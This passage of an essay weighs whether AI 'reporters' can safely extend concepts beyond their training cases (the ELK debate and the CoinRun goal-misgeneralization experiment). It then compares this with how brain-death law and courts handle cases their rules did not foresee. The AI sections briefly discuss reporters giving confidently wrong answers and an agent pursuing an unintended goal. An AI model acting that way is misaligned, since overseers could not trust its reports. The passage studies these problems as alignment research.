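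The general argument has the same form. If people can always find a predictor that does useful computation while a true yes remains outside the easy set, the process can't get stuck before finding every true yes. All the other cases are noes, so the resulting reporter answers correctly throughout *C*.

### Where the information would come from

Flint and his co-authors find no contradiction in this result, but they don't believe it. They think such a reporter would have to extend words like "diamond" and "healthy" to situations that would make people revise those words. It would then know a great deal about human goals, even though people had given it only objective facts about a few easy cases. They ask where the information about our values came from.

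They argue that the identifier would need to know our values even to stop before it reached anything too strange. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so the identifier would have to know those goals to recognise such a moment in advance. The designers could forbid mirror-imaging, but then they would have to deal with the next transformation that nobody had thought of.

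The claim that the labels contain nothing about values seems too strong. As one critic said, the people who chose the paragliding examples revealed something about what they cared about. If every pilot in the data is either both licensed and experienced or neither, a system could notice that the visitor has only one of the two and decline to answer. It would need some built-in preference for natural concepts, in case the unlicensed pilots also all happened to be called John, Sarah or Kelly. Flint agreed that the system should detect unfamiliar cases. But a diamond in a new position is also unfamiliar, and the reporter should answer questions about it without hesitation. He thinks the system has to detect cases that are unfamiliar in a way that matters to us.

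The information could also come from the predictor, which may have learned from far more data than the labelled cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes how a few labels can then be enough. If a pretrained model already has *m* hypotheses about a task, an example that fits only one of them is enough to select it, which provides log *m* bits of information about the task. With 1,024 hypotheses, that is 10 bits. (If half the hypotheses predict "yes" each time, a label eliminates only half of them, and selecting one takes ten examples.)

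This helps only if some easy case distinguishes between the hypotheses. Every ordinary dog that is intact can also eat ordinary food, so examining more ordinary dogs won't show whether "healthy" requires being intact or being able to eat ordinary food.

Another critic suggested dropping the iteration and building the argument on this problem. In the numbered example, suppose the correct answer is "yes" in cases 1, 2 and 4 on one reading of the question, and in cases 1, 2 and 5 on another. Both readings give the same labels for the first three cases. An identifier that can't determine which reading is right can be conservative only if its reporter avoids answering "yes" in both case 4 and case 5, and that reporter isn't helpful.

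Flint objected that this reasoning would also rule out ordinary machine learning. Someone who labels photographs of cats and dogs might have another distinction in mind, but in practice classifiers learn the right one. People also learn each other's concepts from very few examples. That is true, but nobody promises that a cat classifier will never make a mistake. For a guarantee without exceptions, the critic seems right that labels from the easy set aren't enough and that something else has to exclude one of the readings.

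That something could be a preference for simple concepts, or knowledge of how people talk, rather than knowledge of values. *Value laden* calls a category value-laden if an agent can't reliably apply it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Its example is an "important side effect" of a cure for cancer. "Healthy" may be value-laden when the patient is a mirrored dog, but "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" doesn't seem to be, even when a clever thief has made the answer hard to find.

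### Whether the iteration works

The iteration can also fail to make progress. One critic illustrated this with another of the original examples, in which a predictor translates Hungarian essays and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. Suppose people can answer for short, simple essays. A new reporter could handle the same essays with an extra blank space at the end by deleting the space and answering as before. The next reporter could delete two spaces, and so on. Each reporter is conservative and helpful, but the process never gets better at recognising astrology.

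This can't happen with ten cases, because they run out. With infinitely many, adding one case at a time guarantees very little, and the limit of the process needn't be a fixed point. Flint accepted this and suggested requiring each round to solve some percentage of the remaining cases. If each round solved 10%, about half a percent would remain after 50 rounds. But he acknowledged that this requirement is much stronger, so it is easier to doubt that any algorithm could meet it.

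Mistakes are another problem. If a reporter in the second round had wrongly output "yes" in case 6, no later round would have corrected it, and the next identifier would have learned from a false label. Flint thought a weaker guarantee might be enough. One could train several reporters that are each 99% safe, give them different kinds of sensor data, and accept a "yes" only if they all agree.

That works if their mistakes are independent. In a critic's counterexample, each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the true answer is yes up to 0.5. Every reporter outputs "yes" for its own random selection of the true yeses, and also for everything between 0.50 and 0.51. If each selection contains half of the true yeses, about 4% of a single reporter's yeses are wrong. Requiring five reporters to agree removes most of the true yeses but none of the false ones, so about 39% of the remaining yeses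 are wrong. The example is contrived, but reporters trained on the same easy cases could well share a mistake.

Several people objected that repeating a procedure can't create evidence. If the original labels justify only 99% confidence in a new label, adding it to the training set doesn't make it certain. A chain of 100 such steps, each depending on the one before, would warrant only about 37% confidence. Flint said he and his co-authors had written the argument because he shared the intuition that iteration can't work. But he added that the original labels might conceivably contain enough information for the whole extrapolation, in which case the rounds would only be steps in a long calculation. The principle that repetition can't create evidence leaves open how much information the labels contain.

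### Hidden answers and missing answers

The most damaging objection is that the argument changes what *C* means. The definitions limit *C* to cases where the question has a true answer. But Flint and his co-authors seem to have a much larger set in mind when they discuss what the final reporter would have to know, including cases where the meaning of the question depends on human goals. If the mirrored dog isn't in *C*, a reporter that answers correctly throughout *C* doesn't need an answer for it, and if it is, there was never much reason to expect that people could keep finding predictors that do useful computation.

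A reporter that learned to find every hidden theft from a few easy examples would be astonishing, but it wouldn't have to know our values. Narrow elicitation is limited to much the same cases as *C*.

The objection leaves one difficulty, because a conservative reporter is safe only within *C*. The definition allows it to output "yes" about the mirrored dog, so it still needs a way to recognise when it has left *C*.

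One reply is that "true" can be a partial function, which gives no value for some cases. A reporter could answer the easy cases and some of the hard ones, and output "ambiguous" for everything else. A planner can aim for outcomes where the answer is clear, so the reporter doesn't have to find the exact boundary of *C*. If it outputs "ambiguous" too often, it is less useful but still safe.

Another critic thought the process might converge on a set smaller than *C*. Under fairly weak assumptions, some conclusions clearly don't extend the concept too far, such as those that follow logically from the training examples. A method could accept these and stop. There may also be many cases where it is perfectly clear that the diamond is there, although people can't label them, and ELK is mostly about these cases.

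Flint replied to this kind of criticism by asking which of three claims the critic would deny: that the question has a true answer throughout *C*, that the reporter can always generalise a little further, or that it stays conservative. He thought it hard to deny any of them without giving up on automated ontology identification. The second seems easier to deny than that. He and his co-authors never required an identifier to work from every possible easy set, and they say they have no theory of when training will produce a predictor that does useful computation. A reporter that extended the original easy set a long way and then stopped would still be very valuable.

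The authors don't claim to have proved impossibility, and they say that either the formal or the informal half of their argument could be mistaken. The union of conservative reporters is still conservative, and the fixed point follows if useful predictors never run out. The step from there to human values fails for hidden thefts but is more convincing for the pilot and the dog, where people have to decide what they want to use a word for. Knowing exactly when to stop may well require knowledge of human values too, but stopping early requires less. Flint's worry about stopping early is that an AI that refuses every unfamiliar plan may lose to one that takes more risks.

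### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has worked on the same problem under the name "model splintering". *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, claims that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. A model splinters when those features stop occurring together and the label no longer fits well. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The paper's example is a classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It may learn to distinguish white from green, in which case it will fail on a picture of a wolf on grass.

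Armstrong thinks that the number of reasonable extensions varies. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), he gives the example of a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car. The old idea of temperature can be extended in at least two ways, to the quantity in physics and to the feeling of being hot or cold. He also describes images that show one digit above another, where both are 0 or both are 1. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would also work as a feature. New images without labels show which of these features vary separately. If many have a 0 above a 1, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit".

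Armstrong's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a difficulty for any such method. The Bitcoin blockchain (the public record of Bitcoin transactions) reaches a new maximum length almost every day, so every concept is always being applied under new conditions. If someone wants a high bank balance, the data are consistent with their wanting a low one once the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such reversals unless there is evidence for them. He concedes that recognising the blockchain's length as irrelevant takes human judgment, and that whether a concept extrapolates "well" depends on our values. That is close to Flint's position, but Armstrong is more hopeful. He thinks there is no theoretical reason why extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that only experiments will show how hard it is.

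*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports one such experiment. In the video game CoinRun, a player earns a reward by reaching a coin. The researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so that "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then put the coin in random places. The agent reached it in 59.13% of levels, hardly more than the 55.50% reached by a player that only kept moving right.

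Their own method also used 50 of the new levels, without rewards. It produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to "go right" and "get the coin", and a person could choose between them by looking at a picture of each. After that single choice and some more training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

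This supports parts of both positions. The method found where the concept split without any new information about what people wanted, which is encouraging for building a reporter that can detect when to flag a case. But a person still chose between the two goals. The result also covers only one simple game, and the algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that more varied training can remove the ambiguity in the same game. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it wherever it was placed. This works only if someone thinks of the right thing to vary. The dog's owner could show a reporter healthy dogs of every breed and age, in every position, but if she had never heard of molecular handedness, she wouldn't think to include a mirrored one.

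## A patient on a ventilator: when a factual question becomes a value choice

The mirrored dog is hypothetical, but the mechanical ventilator caused a similar problem for the word "dead". For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function all stopped within minutes of each other, because the brain soon died without a heartbeat to supply it with oxygen, and breathing and then the heart stopped when the brain did. A ventilator can keep oxygen in the blood after the brain has stopped working, so the heart goes on beating. Doctors could then agree on the state of every organ in a patient's body and still disagree about whether the patient was dead. As Flint worried, people had to extend an old concept while knowing what each extension would lead to.

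### The Harvard committee

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher and colleagues, 1968), a report by a Harvard Medical School committee, proposed that doctors count a patient as dead once the brain has permanently stopped working, even if the heart is still beating. Such a patient doesn't respond to anything, even intense pain, makes no attempt to breathe, and has no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity helps to confirm the diagnosis. Doctors must repeat the tests at least a day later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

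The committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition of death, both about the consequences of how death is defined. The first was that patients who would never recover were a great burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds. The second was that obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

Beecher's committee also argued that a stopped heart used to be a good enough criterion for death because the brain would die a few minutes later, and because people thought of the heart as the body's central organ. Once ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had died, doctors could no longer judge the brain's state from the heartbeat. But that doesn't show that "dead" had referred to the brain all along. Robert Truog, a paediatric intensive care doctor and ethicist, makes a similar point in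 the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). He says the committee was confident that it could tell when a patient would never wake up, but that the step from there to death isn't entirely intuitive.

At least one court had thought the old concept was clear. In a 1958 case that the committee describes, a man died in a car accident in Arkansas and his wife died after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that both had died at the same instant, because the wife lost her "power to will" in the accident and never regained it. The court refused to hear medical evidence for this, reasoning that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead.

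The committee hoped that if doctors adopted new criteria, courts would follow. In the meantime, it advised doctors to declare the patient dead *before* switching off the ventilator. Otherwise, under a strict application of the law, they would be switching it off on a living person. The order makes no difference to the patient's body, and the committee openly said that it recommended this order to protect doctors legally.

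### One Act and several possible lines

In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states to adopt, produced the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, reports that a large majority of states enacted it with few or no changes. Under the Act, people are dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly ceased, or if "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly ceased.

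That wording is stricter than the tests doctors use. According to Bernat, a neurologist who has defended brain death since the Act was new, up to half of the patients who meet the standard tests for brain death still have some function in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. It continues to supply a hormone that controls the body's water balance. Neurologists consider this trivial, but it is a function of the brain.

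The next table shows how four criteria classify three patients whose hearts are beating. The first has no brain function, and the second has only the hormone function. The third is in a permanent vegetative state and can breathe but has permanently lost consciousness.

| Criterion for death | No brain function | Hormone function only | Permanent vegetative state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation has stopped for good | Alive | Alive | Alive |
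| All functions of the entire brain have stopped | Dead | Alive | Alive |
| Permanent coma, no unaided breathing, no brainstem reflexes | Dead | Dead | Alive |
| Consciousness has gone for good | Dead | Dead | Dead |

In practice, American doctors use something like the third criterion. Britain and India use a brainstem criterion, and *Brain Stem Death* (Debroy, 2026) describes India's new national guidelines for certifying brainstem death. Bernat thinks the brainstem and whole-brain criteria almost always give the same result. They differ in rare cases where an injury destroys the brainstem but spares the rest of the brain.

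### Jahi McMath's two death certificates

On 9 December 2013, Jahi McMath, a healthy 13-year-old, had throat surgery for sleep apnoea in Oakland, California. She bled heavily that evening and her heart stopped. By the time doctors restarted it, her brain was severely injured. Two doctors at the hospital and a third from Stanford found her brain-dead. Her family objected that her heart was still beating. Judge Evelio Grillo ruled that she was dead under California law, according to *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice*, which compares the case with an English one.

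The hospital eventually let her mother take her away, still on a ventilator. Truog (2018), in the special report *Defining Death*, explains that the family chose New Jersey because its law forbids doctors to declare death by brain criteria when this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Jahi spent most of the next four years in an apartment there, where she grew and went through puberty. The index of court papers in Pope's *Jahi McMath* lists a California death certificate dated 12 December 2013 and a New Jersey one dated 22 June 2018. (*The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) gives 18 June for the second death. Hospital records could presumably settle that.)

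The flight to New Jersey did not repair her brain. "She is legally dead in California" and "she is legally alive in New Jersey" were both true. They seem contradictory only if we leave out the states.

People also disagreed about the facts of the case, so it is a less pure example of indeterminacy than it first appears. The neurologist Alan Shewmon, writing in the same special report, agrees that Jahi met the criteria for brain death in December 2013. He later studied 48 home videos, about an hour and a half of footage, in which her mother asked her to move a particular finger or limb. He thinks that her movements followed the requests too quickly and accurately to be chance, and that she was minimally conscious from early 2014. A scan that September showed much more intact brain tissue than he would expect in someone brain-dead for months. He suggests that a trickle of blood, too weak for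 the original scan to detect, had kept the tissue alive.

Other evidence suggests that Jahi was not responsive. She didn't respond to commands when Shewmon examined her in person, and a recording of her brain's electrical activity was flat. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' organisation, considers the movements in the videos spinal reflexes and notes that the family might have chosen which ones to show him. Shewmon answers that such movements were rare when nobody asked for them, and that Jahi's responsive periods came only about three times a week. The videos are interesting, but a controlled test with independent observers would have been much better evidence.

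If Shewmon is right, the California death certificate was wrong by California's own definition, since the loss of function wasn't irreversible. Truog suggests instead that Jahi had been just below the legal line and improved enough to cross it. This fits the biology but creates a problem for the law, because someone who crosses back over the line can't have lost those functions irreversibly.

Shewmon has also collected less disputed cases of "chronic brain death", in which the body survives long after the diagnosis, in one case for more than twenty years. Scans of such patients have consistently shown that the whole brain has turned to liquid and scar tissue. Everyone can agree that the brain is gone and the heart is beating, and still ask whether the patient is dead.

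### Restarting a donor's circulation

The other half of the Act has a similar problem. Many organ donors die after their families decide to withdraw life support. Doctors usually wait about five minutes after the circulation stops and then declare death. By then, Bernat explains, the circulation has stopped *permanently*, because it won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. But it hasn't yet stopped *irreversibly*, because doctors might succeed if they tried.

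The Act requires irreversible cessation. Alexander Capron, who directed the staff of the presidential commission that worked on it, told Bernat that they had used "irreversible" and "permanent" interchangeably without noticing the difference. He later commented that they had meant "permanent". But they seem not to have distinguished the two meanings, like the people who never distinguished mass from weight, so his comment may be more a sensible decision about the word than a report of what they had in mind.

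The difference matters more with a newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion. After doctors declare the donor dead, surgeons clamp the blood vessels to the head and use a pump to restore circulation to the other organs, which keeps them in better condition. The American College of Physicians, quoted in Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024), objects that if circulation can return, the finding that it had irreversibly stopped was "apparently inaccurate". Nader Moazami and other transplant surgeons argue in Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method* that the procedure respects the legal definition of death.

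Replacing "irreversible" with "permanent" wouldn't end the dispute. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross points out in Stein's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* that someone counts as dead by circulatory criteria only if no one tries to restore circulation, but these surgeons do try to restore it. On Bernat's view, though, stopped circulation indicates death only because it leads to the loss of the brain. Someone who accepts this could say that a pump doesn't revive the donor as long as no blood reaches the head.

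Whether blood reaches the head is a factual question. It is an alarming one because, Stein reports, the transplant surgeon Claire Morgan has seen signs of life when the brain's blood supply returned. On 6 November 2026, the board of the US organ transplant network approved the first national policy on the procedure, to take effect on 6 December. Under the policy, surgeons should cut openings in the vessels as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, since most surgeons already do both. Ross's objection would remain even if these measures worked perfectly, because it is to restarting the circulation at all.

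### The paused revision

The Uniform Law Commission began revising the Act in 2021. Its June 2023 draft offered two wordings. One kept the existing criteria. The other replaced "irreversible" with "permanent", and the loss of all brain functions with permanent coma, loss of unaided breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes. The second wording would have moved the law from the second row of the table to the third. Two Catholic bodies, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that it would replace whole-brain death with partial brain death.

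Of 41 organisations whose comments Ariane Lewis studied, 34 favoured revising the Act (NYU Langone Health, 2023). But medical organisations wanted the law to match their tests, while patient advocates wanted to require a family's consent before doctors removed a ventilator. Some religious and patient groups opposed brain criteria altogether. The committee paused in late September 2023, though its leaders wrote in an email that they still hoped "mid-level principles will become apparent" (quoted in Heartland Daily News). The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* page lists the project as not currently active.

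The conflict has continued in the courts. Ma (2026), in *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain death testing*, reports that the parents of a two-year-old girl sued to stop a hospital from testing her for brain death. In Texas, a hospital can withdraw life support once doctors declare a patient brain dead. A state politician who supports the parents said that brain death "is not settled science". There is some scientific uncertainty about the tests, but more research probably wouldn't settle the whole dispute, as his phrase suggests it would.

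### Whether death is a biological fact

Bernat and Shewmon would both reject much of this description of the problem. They think death is a biological event and that the Harvard committee was either right or wrong about when it happens.

For Bernat, death is the end of "the organism as a whole", not of every part. A living body has functions that no single organ performs and that depend on its organs working together. He thinks these functions end when the brain does, and that machines then only keep some of the parts alive. Critics such as Shewmon largely accept this definition of death, but think a brain-dead body can still be an organism as a whole.

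Jahi's case gives the critics some support. In early January 2014 her body was failing, and people cited this as proof that it was no longer an integrated organism. Shewmon attributes the decline to four weeks without food and to untreated hormone deficiencies. She stabilised after she received tube feeding and hormones. If Shewmon is right that she was minimally conscious by then, her recovery is weak evidence about brain-dead bodies. But the twenty-year case raises the same difficulty for Bernat, and nobody claims that that patient was conscious.

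Biology can therefore count against a criterion, which makes the subject less a matter of preference than it might seem. But biology probably cannot settle everything. Bernat and Shewmon could agree on everything a ventilated body does without help and still disagree about how much of that a body must do to count as "an organism as a whole", a phrase that also has borderline cases.

Some philosophers separate the biological question from the moral one. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* suggests that brain-dead patients might be biologically alive but dead in "the socially important sense", because they have lost their moral status. *When does life end?* proposes that for medical purposes death is the permanent loss of the capacity to have interests. Both proposals make the value judgement explicit. Under either one, Shewmon could be right that the organism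 is alive, and nobody would be obliged to keep the ventilator on.

### Why a choice needn't be arbitrary

The committee's own report shows that it chose its definition of death partly for the consequences. It is also plausible that the old concept of death did not settle whether ventilated patients were dead, though this is contested, and the Arkansas court thought the concept did settle it. A sceptic might conclude that the committee's choice was arbitrary. But a choice is arbitrary when there is no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and good or bad consequences are reasons.

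The way people already use the word "dead" also limits which criterion anyone can choose. The criterion in the last row of the table counts permanently vegetative patients as dead, so it would have worked better if the only aim had been to free beds and obtain organs. According to Bernat, medical societies and lawmakers everywhere have rejected it. People regard those patients as alive, so a law that classified them as dead would radically change the concept of death.

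The exact position of a line can still be a little arbitrary. Truog compares brain death to the age of majority. People hardly change on their eighteenth birthday, but eighteen is a better place for the line than seven or thirty.

None of this shows that the committee chose well. Someone could object to its reasons, arguing that it gave too much weight to surgeons and hospitals and too little to families like Jahi's. They would have to defend that objection on its merits.

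Choosing a rule for its consequences also doesn't justify doctors in weighing those consequences when they apply it to a patient. The Harvard committee wanted doctors with no part in any later transplant to decide whether to declare death. The Indian guidelines that Debroy describes similarly forbid letting the possibility of donation influence the diagnosis.

### A test for value choices, and Pluto

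Settling a question about a concept is a value choice if three conditions hold:

1. Everyone agrees on the descriptive facts.
2. More than one way of extending the concept fits how people used it before.
3. The extensions differ in what they permit people to do.

Shewmon's patients with liquefied brains seem to meet all the conditions. Doctors may remove the ventilator and surgeons may take the organs if these patients count as dead, but not otherwise. The dispute about whether Jahi could follow commands fails the first condition, so the remedy was better evidence. Whether a permanently vegetative patient is alive fails the second, because the way people use the word "alive" already settles it.

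Bernat could object that the first condition is never met while people still disagree about death, because he considers death itself a descriptive fact. A practical way to avoid this objection is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from any scan, examination or autopsy. If they don't, more evidence won't settle their disagreement, whichever theory of death is right.

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition of "planet". Astronomers had found other bodies beyond Neptune, including one about as big as Pluto, so they had to either admit more planets or exclude Pluto. The new definition required a planet to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto hasn't done. Astronomers broadly agreed about Pluto's size and orbit, and past usage allowed more than one definition, so the first two conditions held. But very little depended on the result.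 Publishers had to revise textbooks and some people were upset, though nobody gained or lost a right, and a spacecraft already on its way to Pluto continued its mission. The vote was a choice about how to classify things usefully, and an astronomer can now say that Pluto is a dwarf planet without misleading anyone about anything important.

### What an expert witness can report

Suppose a judge asks a neurologist whether a patient on a ventilator is dead. A note to the *Uniform Determination of Death Act* describes the time of death as a fact, which courts may resolve by expert testimony when it is in doubt. In a clear case, where the patient has no brain function and the state has adopted the Act, the neurologist can truthfully answer "yes, under this state's law." The legislature has already made the value choice, so she needn't reopen it or refuse to answer.

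Saying that a patient is dead without adding "under this state's law" can mislead people who aren't asking about the law. According to Project Syndicate's *When Do We Die?*, the chief medical officer of Jahi's hospital told her family, "She's dead, dead, dead." He was reporting the result of the standard tests, and a judge agreed with him. But her family believed that death comes when the heart stops, and no test of her brain could show that this belief was wrong.

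The neurologist can tell such a family that the patient's brain has stopped working, that she doesn't expect it to recover, and how confident she is. She can add that the heart is beating with the ventilator's help, that most doctors would call the patient dead, and that New Jersey would let a family with religious objections refuse this classification. These are all factual claims she could defend if challenged. She can also explain what would happen to the ventilator under each classification without recommending either.

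The witness's task is harder when the law is unclear. If the patient's hypothalamus still works, the standard tests support "dead", but the Act's literal wording supports "alive". A witness who answers only "dead" has decided, without saying so, that this function doesn't count, and the judge may never learn that there was a choice. She should describe the remaining function and say that doctors' guidelines disregard it. The judge can then decide what the statute requires. Courts regularly answer such questions, partly by building on earlier decisions.

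## Vehicles in the park: how courts settle cases a rule did not foresee

The people who drafted the Uniform Determination of Death Act were thinking about ventilators, not about pumps that restart a dead donor's circulation. Anyone who writes a rule has this problem, because the rule stays in force after circumstances change. Courts have dealt with it for centuries. They have less freedom than someone who only reports an answer, because a judge has to find for one side and can't rule that the case is indeterminate.

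### A cat that grows to a giant size

In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined checking the statement "There is a cat next door." You go next door, stroke the animal and hear it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. Was it a cat with extraordinary properties, or does it belong to a new species? Nobody has ever needed a rule for this, so the way people use "cat" doesn't settle the question.

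Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019) that a word has open texture if its established use and all the other facts together could leave unsettled whether it applies to some object. Waismann thought most empirical concepts were like this, even "gold", because chemists could find a substance that passed every test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation.

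He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over actual heaps. A more exact rule would help, as it would for "tall" if we agreed to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards. "Gold" has an open texture even if people never hesitate over actual gold, and no rule can remove it, because nobody can write a rule for a possibility that hasn't occurred to them. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", a word that worked well until technology made it possible for one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child.

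The slow replacement of a diamond's atoms is mostly a problem of vagueness, since we can foresee the borderline cases. Alice's copying machine and Flint's mirrored dog are better examples of open texture, because in ordinary life having Alice's memories always goes with having her body, and having healthy organs always goes with being able to digest food.

One objection is that scientists could discover whether the radiating substance is gold. On a popular view, "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as our samples, so its boundaries depend on chemistry, not on our habits. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people also classify things for other purposes. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects instead that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about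 meaning from questions about knowledge. For example, if the cat grows to the size of a house, we can't tell from the story alone whether we were wrong about what it was all along or there was no fact about whether it was a cat.

When such a case turns up, people can simply decide it, let the word acquire two senses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts note that some open texture may remain after any of these.

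### The park and the war memorial

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought every general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. A judge can apply the rule to the core by deduction: no vehicles are allowed, a car is a vehicle, so no cars are allowed. In the penumbra the second premise is missing, so someone has to decide whether, for example, a bicycle counts as a vehicle.

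In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart gives two reasons why better drafting can't prevent this. Lawmakers don't know every combination of facts that may arise, and they haven't fully decided what they want. By banning cars, they chose peace and quiet over the convenience of drivers. If they never thought about electric toy cars, they never weighed peace and quiet against children's pleasure, so there may be no fact about which of the two they would prefer. This makes the toy car a good candidate for a value choice in the last section's sense.

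Hart didn't think the choice was arbitrary, because a judge can ask whether the toy car is similar enough to an ordinary car in the ways that matter for the rule. He also didn't want lawmakers to remove the choice by insisting that anything with, say, wheels and a motor is a vehicle whatever the consequences. That would settle future cases before anyone knew what they involved.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a fully working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. Their opponents cite the ban on vehicles. As Schauer (2008) explains, the truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, so Fuller was denying that language alone fixes a core, not just adding another example to the penumbra. Fuller thought ordinary cars are easy cases only because the rule must exclude them whether its aim is quiet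 or safety.

His second example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but it seems more sensible to fine the other man.

Fuller's examples are more convincing about rules than about words. The answer to "Is there a vehicle in the park?" seems to be yes, even if the memorial is harmless, and the answer to "Was the passenger asleep?" is certainly yes. The examples make it doubtful that either answer settles whether someone broke the rule. A reporter should therefore keep the question of whether a word applies separate from the question of whether a rule was broken. If an overseer asks whether the ban has been broken, it would be more informative to say that there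 is a working truck on a pedestal and that nobody will drive it.

*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Rodríguez Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested whether ordinary people read rules as Hart or Fuller would. Both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected whether participants thought someone had broken it, though wording had more influence overall. Wording mattered more, and purpose less, when the conditions encouraged participants to reflect rather than answer spontaneously. So the same person may read a rule either way, depending on how carefully they think.

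Tobia, who ran the experiments about Phineas Gage, later compared ways of finding out what "vehicle" and other words ordinarily mean. Some participants used their own understanding of a word, some used a dictionary definition, and others used examples from a large collection of texts. The definitions tended to produce broader categories and the examples narrower ones. Examples from texts can mislead as evidence of meaning, because people write about cars far more often than canoes whether or not a canoe is a vehicle.

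### A stolen aeroplane

The US Supreme Court faced a question like Hart's in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had transported an aeroplane from Ottawa, Illinois, to Guymon, Oklahoma, knowing it was stolen. A trial court sentenced him to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine under a 1919 law against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. The law covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails, so the Court had to decide whether it was a "vehicle".

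The Court reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes accepted that the word could cover something that travels through the air, and that Congress had sometimes used it that way. But he wrote that in everyday speech it suggests something that moves on land, as everything on the law's list did. He refused to extend the law just because the same policy seemed to apply, or because Congress might have chosen broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. He reasoned that people should have fair warning, in language they can understand, of what will count as a crime.

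Holmes pointed out that aeroplanes were well known in 1919, so this wasn't a case of open texture in Waismann's strict sense. Congress just hadn't mentioned them. The decision also relies on the unfairness of imprisoning someone under an unclear rule. That reason is specific to criminal law and doesn't apply to a burglar alarm, or to a reporter whose owner would much rather hear about a doubtful theft than miss one. Congress later added aircraft to the law, which settled the question for later thefts.

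### Dworkin's Sunday contract

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, thought that hard cases nearly always have a right answer, even when lawyers can't agree on it. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a law that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community disagrees about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators had considered the question. Dworkin thought that whether the contract is valid could still have a right answer.

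Dworkin replies that this confuses the word with the law. Judges also use principles of interpretation, and these may give a definite result even if the word doesn't. For example, a legal system could hold that a vague law changes people's rights only in clear cases. If it isn't true that the contract is sacrilegious, judges must then treat it as not sacrilegious, and Tom wins. (Dworkin doesn't recommend this principle. He uses it to show that vague words don't guarantee vague law.)

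An obvious objection is that it may be unclear whether a contract is clearly sacrilegious, a problem called higher-order vagueness. Dworkin answers that his opponent began by dividing all such claims into true, false and neither. If "the contract is sacrilegious" is neither, then "it is true that the contract is sacrilegious" is false, and the principle applies. He admits that a judge might be unable to tell which group a contract belongs to, but he considers this a problem for the three-way division. That reply seems fair against someone who thinks the division is sharp, but it is weaker against a supervaluationist who thinks "borderline" is itself vague.

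In his positive argument, Dworkin compares law to a game in which players discuss the life of David Copperfield beyond what Dickens wrote. They may assert only what best explains the events in the novel. Players can argue about whether David had an affair with his friend Steerforth, and one side may have the better case without being able to prove it. But nothing in the novel bears on whether David had type A blood, so they shouldn't assert that he did or that he didn't. Similarly, Tom's contract is valid if the best justification of the settled law supports its validity more than its invalidity. A justification is better if it fits more of the settled law and if it is morally superior. Dworkin thinks exact ties must be extremely rare in the United States and Britain, because there is so much settled law to fit.

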